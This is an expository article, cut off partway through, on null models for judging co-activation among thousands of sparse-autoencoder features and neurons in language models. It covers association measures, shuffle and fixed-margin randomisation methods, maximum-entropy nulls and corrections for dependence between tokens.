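# Null models for co-activation among thousands of learned features

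## Co-activation data and why they need a null model

Co-activation is the tendency of two parts of a neural network to be active on the same input. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute, record it for thousands of parts and look for structure, such as pairs that are often active together, parts with unusually many partners, and groups that activate as a unit. A null model describes how the data would look if that structure were absent. Researchers need one because thousands of parts form millions of pairs, and some of those pairs will appear related by chance.

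This problem predates language models. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reviews networks built from correlations in psychology, neuroscience, genetics and finance. The most common method is to link two variables whenever their correlation passes a cut-off, which Masuda and colleagues say "suffers from multiple problems".

### The activation matrix

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activations. One coordinate of that list is a neuron. Neurons make awkward objects of study because a single neuron can serve several functions at once, which is the reason Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, give for working with sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network,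 trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. In the notation of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), an SAE turns an activation vector x into a code z and then into a reconstruction x̂:

z = Π(Wᵀ(x − b_pre) + b)

x̂ = Dz + b_pre

Here W and b are the encoder's weights and bias, b_pre is a fixed offset, the columns of D are the dictionary directions, and Π is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Π can be ReLU, which sets negative values to zero; TopK, which keeps only the k largest values; or JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping z sparse. Entry j of z is the activation of feature j on that token.

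Running a body of text through the model and stacking the codes gives a matrix with one row per token and one column per feature, where nearly all entries are zero. Co-activation studies start from this matrix, or from its counterpart for neurons, even if they don't store it. Balcells and colleagues, for example, had 3 trillion activations and kept only running totals for each pair.

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, a researcher records them on 100,000 tokens, and every feature is active on exactly 100 of those tokens. Real features differ widely in how often they fire, but a uniform rate simplifies the arithmetic. Each feature then has a firing rate of 0.001, and an average token has about 16 active features. There are 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 = 134,209,536 pairs of features. If two features fire independently, both are active on a given token with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, so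 their expected co-count, the number of tokens on which both are active, is 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1.

### What counts as firing together

Before computing any statistics, the researcher has to decide whether to keep the graded activations or reduce them to on/off values. Graded values carry more information, but a few tokens with very large activations can dominate a sum of products. On/off values require a threshold, and published thresholds vary widely.

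Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, counts a feature as firing when its activation exceeds 0.000001, which is effectively any activation. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, require an activation above 1. Balcells and colleagues require 20% of the feature's own maximum, reasoning that maxima vary so much that one feature might never reach a fixed cut-off that another almost always passes. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a feature fires on a token also depends on the other tokens in the batch. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, avoids this by calibrating a fixed threshold for each feature on 5 million tokens.

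The unit of text matters at least as much. Balcells and colleagues check whether two features fire on the same token. Duan looks only at the last token of each of 2,048 short passages, so a feature with a firing rate of 0.001 would be active about twice in the sample. Li and colleagues count two features as co-occurring if both fire anywhere in the same 256-token block. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use whole documents, taking each feature's maximum activation over all the tokens.

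Longer blocks are a reasonable choice for anyone asking which features belong to the same kind of text. They also change what chance looks like, by a lot. Cut the 100,000 tokens of the example into 391 blocks of about 256. If a feature's 100 firings were scattered at random, it would turn up in about 88 blocks, and two unrelated features would share about 20. On single tokens the same two features had an expected co-count of 0.1. (Real firings bunch together within documents, so the true figure would be lower than 20, though nowhere near 0.1.)

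### Four measures on one table

Take two features, A and B, on 1,000 tokens. A is active on 50, B on 20, and both on 10.

| | B active | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A silent | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Independent features with these rates would share 50 × 20 / 1,000 = 1 token on average. The observed co-count is ten times that.

The Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The covariance is 0.010 − 0.050 × 0.020 = 0.009 and the standard deviations are 0.218 and 0.140, so the correlation is 0.295.

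The phi coefficient, computed from the counts, is (10 × 940 − 40 × 10) / √(50 × 950 × 20 × 980) = 0.295. Phi is the Pearson correlation of two on/off variables, so the two measures differ only when the correlation uses graded activations.

The Jaccard similarity of two features is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is active. If one feature is active on 50 tokens, the other on 20, and both on 10, their similarity is 10 / (50 + 20 − 10) = 0.167.

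Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of the observed joint probability to the joint probability expected under independence. If two features are active with probabilities 0.050 and 0.020, and both are active with probability 0.010, their PMI is log₂(0.010 / (0.050 × 0.020)) = log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

So the association is modest by phi, weak by Jaccard and strong by PMI. Part of the trouble is that phi has a ceiling. B fires only 20 times, so it can share at most 20 tokens with A, and even then phi would reach only 0.62. For firing rates p and q the highest possible value is

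(min(p, q) − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

which equals 1 only when the rates are equal, as Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, show. Their motivating case is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 197 of 199 vaccinated patients recovered against 139 of 158 unvaccinated ones. Phi is 0.23. Cole's coefficient, which for a positive association divides the covariance by the largest value the two rates allow, is 0.83. They conclude that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, and that it should not serve as a measure of dependence.

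For SAE work, that verdict seems half right. Phi is fine for finding duplicate features, where the question is sameness, but it will miss a narrow feature nested inside a broad one. A feature active on 100 of 100,000 tokens, all of them among the 1,000 tokens of a broader feature, gets a phi of only 0.31. Levinson writes that changes in firing rates "do not by themselves change" phi. This holds for independent features, whose true phi is zero whatever their firing rates, but not in general. Phi's minimum also depends on firing rates. In the 16,384-feature example, two features that never fire together have a phi of −0.001, so phi barely distinguishes mutual exclusion from independence.

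PMI has the opposite fault, since it rises as events get rarer. In *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, Williams (2022) holds the odds ratio at 16 while both rates fall from 0.5 to 0.001, and PMI rises from 0.678 to 3.958 bits. The odds ratio is the product of the two agreeing cells of the table divided by the product of the two disagreeing ones, and rescaling the firing rates does not change it. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) traces the fault to the use of probabilities alone, which ignore the amount of evidence. Two features that each fire once in 100,000 tokens, on the same token, have a PMI of 16.6 bits, while two that fire together on the same 1,000 tokens have a PMI of 6.6 bits. A list sorted by PMI would rank the single coincidence above the 1,000 joint firings. Jiang and colleagues use a normalised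 version, which divides PMI by minus the logarithm of the joint probability, but this does not help here because both pairs then score the maximum of 1.

Jaccard similarity does not correct for chance. Two unrelated features have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33 if each is active on half of all tokens, but only about 0.0005 in the 16,384-feature example. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature novel if its best match in a set of ordinary SAEs has a Jaccard similarity below 0.1. Random firing sets of the same rarity also routinely fall below 0.1, so rarity alone accounts for part of the apparent novelty.

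### Null models, p-values and surrogate data

Each of these numbers therefore needs to be compared with what it would be if the two features were unrelated but otherwise unchanged. A null model provides this comparison if it is specific enough to generate data. In the simplest null model for co-activation, every feature fires independently on every token, at its own observed rate. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* adds the condition that null systems must resemble the original data in some meaningful way, and choosing which properties to preserve takes most of the skill.

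The p-value is the probability that the null model produces a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null model is true, and it does not measure how strong the association is.

When no formula gives the p-value, researchers generate surrogate data from the null model, usually by shuffling the real data. They compute the same statistic on each surrogate, and the p-value is the share of surrogates with a result at least as extreme as the real one. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* describes this procedure for brain networks. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a simple shuffle to test whether SAE features persist through a document. For each feature, it computes the share of adjacent pairs of text chunks in which the feature is active in both chunks, then subtracts the same share for length-matched pairs shuffled across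 documents. The shuffle breaks the link between neighbouring chunks, so any persistence that remains after the subtraction is associated with the document.

### Four ways a pattern can mislead

Sampling noise is the simplest reason a pair can score high. Co-counts are whole numbers, and in the 16,384-feature example the expected co-count is 0.1, so a pair that shares one token is at ten times expectation. Its PMI is 3.32 bits, the same as for A and B, which shared ten tokens. Over all 134 million pairs, chance alone would produce about 13.4 million single occurrences. This makes it hard to apply the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's view, quoted by Williams, that if events are rare enough "even a single occurrence is significant".

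Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations resting on fewer than about ten co-activations may be spurious. In their data, 86% of pairs between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-small had ten or fewer after 10 million tokens. This rule of thumb is rather crude, though, because it ignores how many co-activations would be expected by chance. Ten shared tokens are overwhelming evidence of an association if the expected number is 0.1, but almost no evidence if it is nine.

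Searching many pairs for the largest value also turns up extreme values by chance. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance for any single pair will occur about 134 times among 134,209,536 unrelated pairs, and a p-value below 0.05 will occur about 6.7 million times if the p-values are accurate. Researchers tend to look at the top of the sorted list, where the most extreme pairs are, so a fair test compares the largest observed value with the largest value in each surrogate dataset. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this for single features. It finds the feature whose mean activation differs most between two groups of inputs, a difference of 31.55, and compares it with the largest differences that appear when the group labels are random.

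A null model can also be rejected for uninteresting reasons. The independence model treats tokens as separate draws, but real tokens come in sentences and documents, so the data can contradict the model even when the two features are not linked. Levinson trains an SAE with a penalty meant to make its features more independent and finds that the mean absolute phi falls by 7.5%. A t-test over about 209 million pairs gives t = −53.1. This test also wrongly assumes independence, in this case between pairs. Each of the 20,480 features appears in 20,479 pairs, so one odd feature shifts thousands of observations at once.

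Levinson also gives a better basis for judging the gap of 0.00017 between the penalised SAE and its baseline. Four SAEs trained without the penalty vary by about 0.00001. But those four average 0.00215, while the unpenalised baseline in the main comparison has 0.00227, so the penalised SAE, at about 0.00210, is much closer to the four than to its own baseline. The penalty may well work, but the t-value is a poor guide to how confident one should be.

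Finally, a real association can come from something other than the model's computation, such as the dictionary. If two features are near-copies, they fire together whatever the model does with the information. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that about 1,700 features of an SAE trained on the image-and-text model CLIP are potentially redundant, because each has a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with its closest sibling.

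The other source is the text. Jiang and colleagues find that question-and-answer features co-occur with software features, and after reading the passages they trace this to discussions in the style of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site that supplied much of the data. This is a useful finding for their study of the text, but it could mislead someone studying the model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar outcome for features that seemed to track reasoning. Particular tokens or short stretches of context explain the vast majority of these features, and no genuine reasoning features remain. Masuda and colleagues describe the same problem in genetics, where the expression of two genes can rise and fall together simply because the individuals in the sample lived at different temperatures. Collecting more data does not help, because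 the association is real and only becomes more significant as the sample grows.

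## Choosing what the null model keeps fixed

A null model preserves some properties of the data and randomises the rest. Rejecting the null shows only that the data contain something the randomisation destroyed, not what it is. To attribute a high co-count to a link between two features, a researcher therefore has to preserve every other property that could have produced it.

Ecologists have argued since the 1970s over what a null model should keep fixed, using tables much like an activation matrix, with species in place of features and islands in place of tokens. In 1975 Jared Diamond described bird species that never shared an island and inferred that competition kept them apart. Four years later Connor and Simberloff replied that many such tables resemble random ones with the same row and column totals. *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns* (Gotelli, 2000) compares nine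 null models and includes data on West Indian finches. The finch table has 17 species, 19 islands and 55 occurrences, and 91 of the 136 species pairs never share an island. A null model that lets the 55 occurrences fall anywhere in the table produces about 71 such pairs on average, so 91 suggests avoidance (p = 0.001). Keeping each species' number of islands and each island's number of species fixed raises the average to 89, and 91 is then no longer significant evidence of avoidance (p = 0.24).

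A stricter null can also strengthen a finding. Gotelli also used a graded score that counts partial separation between species. With that score, the full shuffle gave no sign of avoidance, while the null that fixed both sets of totals gave strong evidence of it (p < 0.001).

### Shuffling everything, or one feature at a time

The weakest null keeps only the total number of firings and scatters them at random over the whole matrix. In the 16,384-feature example, that means 1,638,400 firings in about 1.6 billion cells. This matters little in the example, where all features fire at the same rate, but real rates differ widely. Suppose one feature is active on 5,000 of the 100,000 tokens and another on 2,000. If they are unrelated, they share about 5,000 × 2,000 / 100,000 = 100 tokens. A full shuffle leaves each with only about 100 firings and an expected co-count of 0.1, so the pair would seem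 to fire together a thousand times more often than expected by chance, only because both features are common.

A feature-wise shuffle avoids this by permuting each feature's column separately. Each feature's firings land on random tokens, but their number stays exactly the same, whereas the independence model preserves it only on average. Both models give the same expected co-count. For rare features the variances are also nearly equal, within 0.2% of each other when two features each fire on 100 of 100,000 tokens. If each feature fires on half of the tokens, the variance is 18,750 under independence and 6,250 under the shuffle. The shuffle is the better default, and it requires no simulation because the co-count of two shuffled features follows the hypergeometric distribution.

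Gotelli measured how often each null model gives a false positive. He generated random matrices from the finch totals in four ways and tested them with up to four co-occurrence statistics, at a level where 10% of tests should reject by chance. The full shuffle rejected 49% of the time. Shuffling each species separately and fixing both margins each rejected 6% of the time. The null that preserved the island totals but not the species totals did worst, rejecting 70% of the time. He concluded that a null has to preserve how common each species is, and that preserving the island totals matters surprisingly little.

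That second conclusion may not carry over to SAE features. The finch table has 19 islands with between one and seven species each, whereas a study of 100,000 tokens can detect much smaller biases. A feature-wise shuffle destroys the token totals, meaning the number of features active on each token, along with the order of the tokens. (*CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for analysing neural networks, deals with order by shifting each neuron's whole record in time, which keeps its runs of activity intact.)

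### Keeping both margins exactly

Ecologists call a null that preserves both margins "fixed-fixed". Under it, Ulrich and Gotelli (2012) write, a non-random pattern has to go beyond what the marginal totals determine. The simplest way to generate surrogates is by swapping. Take four tokens and four features:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
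| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

1. Pick two tokens and two features at random, say tokens 1 and 3 and features A and C.
2. Look at the four cells where they cross. Token 1 has A active and C silent, and token 3 has the reverse, so the cells form a checkerboard.
3. Flip all four cells. Token 1 now has C in place of A, and token 3 has A in place of C.
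4. If the cells do not form a checkerboard, change nothing but still count the attempt. Tokens 1 and 2 with features A and B would be such a case, since all four cells are active.
5. Repeat many times, then record the co-counts.

After the one flip, the matrix is:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
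| Token 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Every total is the same as before, but the co-count of A and B has dropped from 2 to 1. This matrix is small enough to list all 48 matrices with the same margins. A and B share two tokens in 4 of them, one token in 32 and none in 12, so the p-value of the original co-count is 4/48, or 0.083. Under a feature-wise shuffle it would be 1/6, or 0.167, so fixing the token totals as well halves the p-value in this example.

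Leaving the failed attempts in step 4 out of the count biases the result. Strona, Nappo and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in *The Babe Ruth Algorithm* with the five 3-by-3 matrices whose row and column totals are both 1, 2, 1. One of the five can be reached by four different swaps and each of the others by three, so a long run that counts only successful swaps would spend 25% of its time on that matrix instead of the correct 20%.

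Swapping is also slow when most cells are empty. *A Fast MCMC for the Uniform Sampling of Binary Matrices* (2019) reports that only about 3% of the 10,608 two-by-two selections in Darwin's finch data form a checkerboard, the pattern a swap requires. In the 16,384-feature example, the share would be about one in 500,000, and moving every firing once would take about 400 billion attempted swaps.

Strona and colleagues' own algorithm, now known as Curveball, picks two tokens, sets aside the features active on both, and trades some of the features active only on the first for an equal number active only on the second. Each token keeps its number of active features, and each feature keeps its number of firings. On a half-full 100-by-100 matrix, fewer than 200 trades mixed the entries as thoroughly as about 50,000 swaps, in about a twentieth of the time. *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary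 Matrices* (2020) cites a proof by Carstens that Curveball can sample all matrices with the given margins equally often. The gain should be larger for SAE features, since two tokens with 16 active features each will usually have none in common, and a single trade can then redistribute 32 firings.

Neither method has a simple rule for when to stop. *Comparing the Switch and Curveball Markov Chains for Sampling Binary Matrices* (2017) describes the mixing time, the number of steps after which the current matrix is almost a uniform random draw, but in practice researchers rely on diagnostics. For example, *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) ran four chains, discarded the first 50 sweeps of each, then saved a matrix every ten sweeps until it had 10,000 per chain. About 63% of trades changed the matrix, which showed that the chains were moving.

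That study also sorted its records into 30 strata by year. Interpretability researchers could similarly trade only between tokens from the same source, such as code or news. Each feature would then keep its total within each source, and two features would no longer look linked just because both are more active on code.

### Keeping both margins on average

Simulation becomes impractical with millions of pairs. Simulating 1,000 surrogates cannot establish a p-value much below 0.001. A common correction for multiple testing divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of pairs, which is 134,209,536 in the example. Resolving p-values at the corrected threshold takes about 2.7 billion surrogate matrices.

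*Meta-validation of bipartite network projections* (2021) describes maximum-entropy models as the alternative. These preserve the margins only on average and are otherwise as random as possible. The version for two-sided data such as features and tokens is the bipartite configuration model. It gives feature j a probability of firing on token i of

p_ij = x_i y_j / (1 + x_i y_j),

with one number x_i for each token and one number y_j for each feature. A computer adjusts these numbers until the probabilities for each feature add up to its observed firing total, and the probabilities for each token add up to its observed number of active features. All cells are then independent, so the expected co-count of features j and l is the sum of p_ij p_il over all tokens, and the p-value comes from a formula instead of a simulation.

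*How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (Catalano and Mantegna, 2026) gives an approximation for sparse data, in which the probability that a feature fires on a token is roughly the token's total times the feature's total, divided by the number of firings in the whole matrix. In the 16,384-feature example, each feature's probability of firing on a token with 32 active features is 32 × 100 / 1,638,400, or about 0.002, twice the average rate.

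Graded activations make all of this harder. *Beyond node strengths* (2026) tests sums of products of graded values and finds no closed formula for their p-values, and which links pass the test depends strongly on the null model. The paper argues convincingly for randomising the original two-sided data rather than the finished table of pairwise scores, because quite different data can produce similar scores.

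### How token totals create correlation

Suppose that exactly k of m features fire on every token and that all features are alike. A feature that fires takes up one of the k places and leaves fewer for the others, so every pair is negatively correlated. The size of the effect follows from the variance of the number of active features, which is zero because that number never changes. It also equals the sum of the features' variances plus all their covariances. Writing v for the variance of one feature and c for the covariance of a pair,

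0 = mv + m(m − 1)c, so c/v = −1/(m − 1).

This ratio is the phi coefficient of every pair, whatever the features represent. For 16 features it is −0.067. For 16,384 it is only −0.00006, but at such low firing rates that still lowers the expected co-count by about 6%, from 0.1 to 0.094.

TopK SAEs impose a budget of this kind by design. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a TopK SAE used most of its features rarely and a minority heavily. In such a case, the negative correlation falls mostly on pairs of heavily used features. Applying a further threshold to the activations loosens the budget. Masuda and colleagues describe a similar effect in chemistry, where conservation of mass forces at least one pair of substances in a closed reaction cycle to be negatively correlated.

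In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) trained a network to compress text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole documents, into 16 on/off bits, with a penalty that pushes each document towards six active bits. On 127,600 news items, the average was 5.94 active bits, and 87% of items had five to seven. Of the 120 pairs of bits, 77 were negatively correlated. Iacus and Qi caution that pushing documents towards a fixed number of active bits can produce negative dependence by itself, so these correlations are not enough to show that the paired bits have opposite meanings.

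The average phi that Iacus and Qi observed between pairs of bits follows from how little the number of active bits varies. That number would have a variance of 3.732 if the bits were independent, but the observed variance was 1.067. The covariances of the 120 pairs must therefore add up to (1.067 − 3.732) / 2 = −1.333, which gives a mean phi of about −0.048, the value they observed. The average thus adds no information beyond the activity totals, and a pair with a phi of zero is more positively associated than the average pair. Iacus and Qi state that judging individual pairs would take a null that preserves both margins, which they did not run.

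Uneven token totals have the opposite effect. In the example with 16,384 features, suppose that 10% of the tokens account for half of all firings. Each feature then fires 50 times among those 10,000 tokens and 50 times among the other 90,000. Even if features fire independently within each group, the expected co-count is 10,000 × 0.005² + 90,000 × (50/90,000)² = 0.28. This is nearly three times the feature-wise expectation for every one of the 134 million pairs, though no two features have any particular connection. Phi is only about 0.002, but the mean absolute phi in Levinson's SAEs is roughly the same size, so a training penalty could in principle lower that mean just by evening out the token totals.

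For many rare features with equal firing rates, a single factor covers both effects. If k̄ is the mean number of active features per token and V is its variance, the average co-count is about

1 + V/k̄² − 1/k̄

times what a feature-wise shuffle predicts. The factor is 1 when the variance equals the mean, smaller when an activity budget holds the totals steady, and larger when some tokens are much busier than others. Anyone with an activation matrix can compute it in seconds, and it is worth doing before choosing a null. (Catalano and Mantegna derive the first two terms for the maximum-entropy null. The last term is absent there because that null lets token totals fluctuate.)

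Catalano and Mantegna tested three datasets under several nulls, always with a significance threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of pairs. The table lists the number of significant pairs and the factor calculated from their published totals.

| Items paired, and where they co-occur | Factor | Both margins exact | Both margins on average | Feature-wise shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms, in gene families | 1.81 | 882 | 604 | 2,067 |
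| Countries, in exported products | 1.22 | 672 | 291 | 1,532 |
| Ingredients, in recipes | 0.85 | 373 | 228 | 293 |

In each dataset, the factor correctly predicts whether the feature-wise null finds more or fewer pairs than the exact null, even though the rates are unequal. Where the factor exceeds 1, the feature-wise null finds every pair that the exact null finds, plus another 1,185 pairs of organisms and 860 pairs of countries. Recipes are more like a TopK SAE, with about six ingredients each and little variation, and for them the feature-wise null adds no pairs and misses 80. The maximum-entropy null never adds a pair, but it misses between 32% and 57% of the pairs the exact null finds, mainly because it overestimates how much co-counts vary. Catalano and Mantegna use the exact null as a benchmark without treating it as the truth, but it is still worth checking a shortlist of pairs against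 it by simulation if there is enough compute.

Neuroscientists disagreed over the same issue. Berkes and colleagues reported in 2011 that spontaneous firing patterns in the visual cortex of ferrets closely match the patterns recorded while the animals watch films. Their surrogate data preserved only each neuron's firing rate. In 2012 Okun and colleagues also preserved the distribution of how many neurons were active at once, and argued that swings in overall activity could explain the match. Fiser, Lengyel and colleagues, including Berkes, replied in 2013 in *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations*. They accepted the stricter null but objected to how Okun's group used it.

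Okun's group compared surrogate spontaneous activity with surrogate film-evoked activity and found that the two matched. But if two real datasets match in every respect, surrogates built from them will match too, so this comparison reveals little. Fiser and colleagues instead compared surrogate spontaneous activity with real evoked activity, and found a clear mismatch in adult animals. They were defending their own result, but their reasoning is sound. It also applies to comparing co-activation in two SAEs, where surrogate data from one should be compared with real data from the other.

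### Rotating the neurons

Shuffles are of little use for some questions. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examines whether separately trained copies of a model develop the same neurons. The study recorded activations on 100 million tokens in five copies of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random starting point. For each neuron in one copy, it found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. With so many tokens, shuffling well-behaved activations would produce best-match correlations of only about 0.0005, and nearly every neuron's real best match would exceed this baseline.

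They used a random rotation as the baseline. Multiplying a layer's activations by a random matrix replaces its neurons with random mixtures of neurons. The mixtures draw on the same information and the same tokens, but none of them corresponds to a single neuron. The excess correlation of neuron i is the average, over the four other copies, of

(highest correlation of i with any neuron) − (highest correlation of i with any mixture).

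Searching over thousands of candidates inflates both maxima, and subtracting one from the other also accounts for this. Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253 (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. In GPT2-small the share was 4.16%. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists, and they report no p-value.

A high excess shows that individual neurons match across copies better than random directions do, but the matches may still be uninteresting. For example, 105 of the universal neurons are associated with the marker that begins a text, which every copy receives in the same place. The rotation also doesn't preserve sparsity. Most universal neurons fire rarely and strongly, so a mixture of thousands of neurons, which is active to some degree on nearly every token, matches them poorly. Part of the excess may come from this difference in how activations are distributed.

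*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same baseline to five copies of GPT-2 Small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The share of neurons above 0.5, the threshold for counting as universal, rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000. At the last checkpoint, a threshold of 0.4 would have given 11.33% and a threshold of 0.6 would have given 2.41%, so the rise during training is better supported than any particular percentage. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them little, which is surprising because the others make up about 95% of the total.

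### Matching the null to the question

The strictest null cannot be used to test whether features in general tend to fire together, because it fixes the token totals. A token with s active features contributes s(s − 1)/2 joint firings, so every surrogate has the same total number of joint firings. With that total fixed, if some pairs fall below expectation, others must lie above it. This helps explain why the same null can classify one matrix as both segregated and aggregated, as Ulrich and Gotelli (2013) report in *Pattern detection in null model analysis*. They suggest breaking such matrix-wide results down into individual pairs.

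Preserving a margin can also hide the effect under study. Gotelli reports the objection that competition drives some species extinct, so a null that preserves each species' frequency may "smuggle in" the competition. Features in a TopK SAE also compete for places, and one may be rare because another usually displaces it. A null that keeps both firing rates includes that rarity in its baseline. Gotelli answers that letting the totals vary produces far too many false positives, which seems the greater danger for pairs of SAE features.

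| Question | Suitable null | What rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Do firings fall evenly over features and tokens? | Full shuffle | Some unevenness, perhaps only in firing rates |
| Do two features fire together more than their firing rates predict? | Feature-wise shuffle | An association that busy tokens alone may explain |
| Do they fire together more than firing rates and token totals predict? | Swaps or trades that keep both margins | An association beyond the margins, though its source may be the text or the dictionary |
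| The same, with too many pairs to simulate | Maximum-entropy null | The same, with more real associations missed |
| Do features in general fire together, or crowd each other out? | Feature-wise shuffle, applied to the variance of token totals | Token totals that vary more, or less, than independent firing allows |
| Do two features fire together more than their own runs of activity predict? | Shifted records or shuffled blocks | An association that those runs cannot explain |
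| Do neurons match across models better than random directions do? | Random rotation | Individual neurons matter, for important or trivial reasons |
| Does an association depend on what the model learned? | Untrained network or random dictionary | A contribution from training |
| Do features form denser groups than their numbers of links predict? | Random graph with the same numbers of links | Grouping beyond what well-connected features produce |

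## Allowing for dependence between tokens

Shuffling single tokens treats 100,000 tokens as 100,000 independent observations, which overstates the evidence. A language model computes a token's activations from that token and the text before it, so neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and a document's topic can activate a set of features together. If two unrelated features each fire in long runs, their runs will sometimes overlap by chance, and a single overlap produces many joint firings.

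The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) recounts his example, a correlation between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) compared the activity of about 40,000 mouse neurons with Bitcoin and Ethereum prices at the time of the recording. About 70% of the neurons showed a significant correlation, and about 35% still did after a strict correction for multiple testing. The correction could not help much because it assumes the individual p-values are valid.

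Harris defines a correlation between two series as a relationship that holds across repeats of the experiment, not just across time points within one recording. For SAE features, a new document is the closest equivalent to a repeat.

### How long features stay active

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the activation vectors of the 500 preceding tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation vector. Any 500 vectors would explain some of that variance, so not all of the 80% is due to context. The correlation between a token and its predecessors also changed with position in the text, which is a problem for some of the remedies below.

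In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used SAEs with 16,384 features each to measure how much of the extra signal along a single feature's direction remains some number of tokens after the feature fires. The signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in control texts that joined sentences from different documents, so part of the persistence comes from the document as a whole. They also trained an SAE that learns a persistence coefficient between 0 and 1 for each feature. Most features had low coefficients, and a small tail had high ones. The median was 0.125 for Pythia-160M and 0.338 for the much larger Pythia-12B. These coefficients are not autocorrelations, but they suggest that dependence between tokens is a bigger problem in larger models.

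### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent tokens that would carry as much information as the dependent tokens observed. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces its use for correlations to Bartlett in 1935.

Suppose features A and B are unrelated. Write ρ_A(k) for the autocorrelation of A at lag k, the correlation between A's activation on one token and its activation k tokens later. The estimated correlation r of A and B is essentially an average of n products, one per token. For two tokens k apart, these products have correlation ρ_A(k)ρ_B(k), so

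variance of r ≈ (1/n) × (1 + 2 Σ ρ_A(k)ρ_B(k)),

with the sum running over all lags from 1 upwards. If the autocorrelations decay geometrically, as aᵏ and bᵏ, the sum equals ab/(1 − ab), which gives the formula that Haas, Goswami and von Luxburg (2022) use in *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction*. The effective sample size is then

n_eff = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab).

When both features have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, the effective sample size is n(1 − 0.81)/(1 + 0.81), or about 0.105n. The 100,000 tokens are then equivalent to about 10,500 independent ones, and chance correlations are about three times as large as a token-level shuffle predicts. If only one feature is autocorrelated, the product of the two autocorrelations, ab, is zero and the effective sample size is n.

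Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated pairs of unrelated on/off series, each 300 steps long, with a 10% chance per step of jumping to a random state. This gives each series a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, so the 300 steps provide about as much evidence about whether a pair is related as 31 independent steps would. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two-by-two tables, usually rejected independence even though the series were unrelated.

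The correction has to suit each pair of features, because autocorrelation time varies a lot among SAE features. *Statistical approaches to temporal and spatial autocorrelation in resting-state functional connectivity* describes a common version in brain imaging that uses one average autocorrelation time for the whole image, and notes that it is accurate only where that time varies little.

For rare features, correcting the variance is not enough. Suppose that each of the 16,384 features fires in ten randomly placed runs of ten tokens, instead of on 100 scattered tokens. Two unrelated features still share 0.1 tokens on average, but about 98% of pairs now share none and the rest tend to share several. About 1.1% of pairs, or 1.5 million, share five or more, while a feature-wise shuffle predicts about eight such pairs. The effective sample size is about 15,000, and a normal approximation based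 on it would give a chance of roughly one in a billion of sharing five or more. Its variance is right, but a normal distribution is a poor fit for counts that are mostly zero and occasionally large. Surrogates that keep the runs intact handle this better than any formula.

### Documents as clusters

Geometric decay is a poor description of a topic, which may last for a whole document. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level content stays roughly constant throughout a sequence. Two distant tokens are then as closely related as two neighbours, and the formula for clustered samples applies:

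n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

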